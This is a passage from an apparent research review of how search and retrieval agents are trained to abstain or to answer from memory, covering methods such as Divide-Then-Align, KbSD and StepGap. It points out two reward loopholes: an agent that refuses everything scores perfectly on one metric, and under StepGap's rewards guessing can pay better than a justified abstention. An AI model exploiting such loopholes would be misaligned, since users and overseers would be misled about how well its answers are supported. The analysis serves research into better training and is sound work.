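Abstention-aware reinforcement learning gives some credit for evidence. A second judging model scores how many of the facts needed for the answer appear in the agent's citations, and this score has a weight of 3, compared with 2 for the outcome. An agent that answers correctly from memory can therefore still lose citation credit. But GRPO compares runs on the same question, so if the index lacks a fact, every run misses it, and the citation score does little to favor abstaining over guessing.

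The difference would matter most for a model with a good memory. If Claude Opus 5.5 had a 44% chance of being right on every index hole, close to its record on Natural Questions, the rule at $\gamma = 0.2$ would have it keep answering, while the rule at $\gamma = 1$ would have it abstain. Regime Boundary Alignment would have it abstain no matter how good its memory was.

### Methods that allow answers from memory

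Some training methods teach the model to answer from memory when the search fails, and to abstain only when memory fails too. In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) sort questions by whether the model can answer them closed-book and whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. They train the model on pairs of better and worse replies, where "I don't know" is the better reply only when both sources fail. In that case, they mark even the correct answer as worse, because rewarding it could encourage speculation.

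The starting model, a version of Llama-2-7B, never abstained. After training, it abstained on 65.0% of the questions that neither the passages nor its memory could answer. However, 38.3% of its abstentions were on questions that one of these sources could answer. Accuracy fell from 61.7% to 52.8% when only the passages had the answer, and from 76.3% to 68.9% when only the model's memory had it.

Sun and colleagues also trained a version that abstains whenever the passages lack the answer, as the evidence-only rule requires. It scored 58.9% overall, counting correct abstentions as right, compared with 64.1% for the main version. Part of the gap arises because the scoring credits right answers from memory. But this version also made less use of good passages, answering 41.7% of questions correctly when only the passages had the answer.

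When Li and colleagues tried Divide-Then-Align on their own data, the model answered every unsupported question and got only 33.74% of the supported ones right. This result is a weak basis for dismissing the method. Divide-Then-Align trains models to answer from memory when they can, so on some questions the model was bound to break the rule of answering only from evidence. Sun and colleagues' own model abstained often, so the way Li and colleagues adapted the method to their data may explain why their model never did.

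*KbSD* (Feng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) applies the same four-way sorting to search agents. During training, a copy of the model receives hints about how reliable its memory is, how good the search results are and whether it should abstain. The copy writes out its reasoning, and the original model learns to reproduce that reasoning word by word without seeing the hints. A penalty for refusing answerable questions is meant to limit false refusals.

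Feng and colleagues report that the average "unreliability rate" on a 7-billion-parameter model fell to 41.18%, from 57.99% with an earlier method that uses the same sorting but scores only complete runs. On a 3-billion-parameter model, it fell from 64.32% to 47.60%. The unreliability rate is 100% minus the sum of the answer score (word overlap with the reference) and the refusal rate. Every refusal counts as reliable, so an agent that refused everything would have a perfect rate of 0%. The drop alone therefore can't show whether the agent chose its refusals better or just refused more often.

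### Rewards for each hop

*Search-G1* (2026) gives extra reward when a correct answer after a search depends on the retrieved text, because a reward based on the final answer doesn't measure whether evidence supports it. Other designs reward individual facts. *EG-GRPO* (2026) splits the evidence for each question into separate claims and rewards the agent at the step where it first finds each one. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) uses a model to break each question into single-hop statements, which become a scoring checklist.

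*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) presents 14,000 training questions of one to four hops, with a record of each sub-question, the passage that answers it and the earlier answers it depends on. A program can use these records to give the agent credit for finding a passage whether or not it has found the evidence for the earlier hops, or only if it has. In the library example, the stricter version would give no credit for Kvitt's biography until the agent had found the page that names her as the architect.

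These rewards should make agents better at finding evidence, and so leave fewer hops without evidence. But rewarding an agent for the facts it finds doesn't teach it what to do when a fact is missing.

*StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to rewarding an agent for leaving a hop unanswered. A checker that combines a language model with an NLI model labels every step of a run. A supported step earns 0.20, a step with irrelevant evidence loses 0.10, and a step with relevant but incomplete evidence loses 0.05. If the agent writes that something "cannot be determined" and the evidence confirms this, the step counts as supported. After a gap, the agent also earns 0.10 for trying a new query or loses 0.15 for ignoring the gap.

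On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised exact match from 32.1% to 35.4%. The checker had an F1 score of 72.0 for detecting gaps on 181 steps that people had labelled, so some of the rewards go to the wrong steps.

The final answer still counts for much more than any single step, with 1 point for an exact match and none for an abstention. Ignoring the follow-up rewards, a justified abstention at the last step scores 0.20. A guess based on irrelevant evidence scores $p - 0.10$ on average, where $p$ is the probability of an exact match, so guessing scores higher whenever $p$ is above 0.30. An agent trained this way could learn to leave an early hop unanswered and still guess at the end.

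Gu and colleagues train a model to abstain from questions that lack a necessary fact. The model first writes a verdict, "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE", and then its reply. It earns one reward for abstaining correctly and another for keeping its reply consistent with the verdict. When they used a simpler reward without the verdict, the model's reasoning became much shorter. They think it had partly learned to associate short reasoning with abstention. A search agent could write such a verdict at every hop, but their experiments had no search tool.

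Most of the models in these search and reading experiments have 3 to 13 billion parameters. They can recall much less than a model such as Opus 5.5, so it is uncertain how well the same training would keep a larger model from answering from memory.
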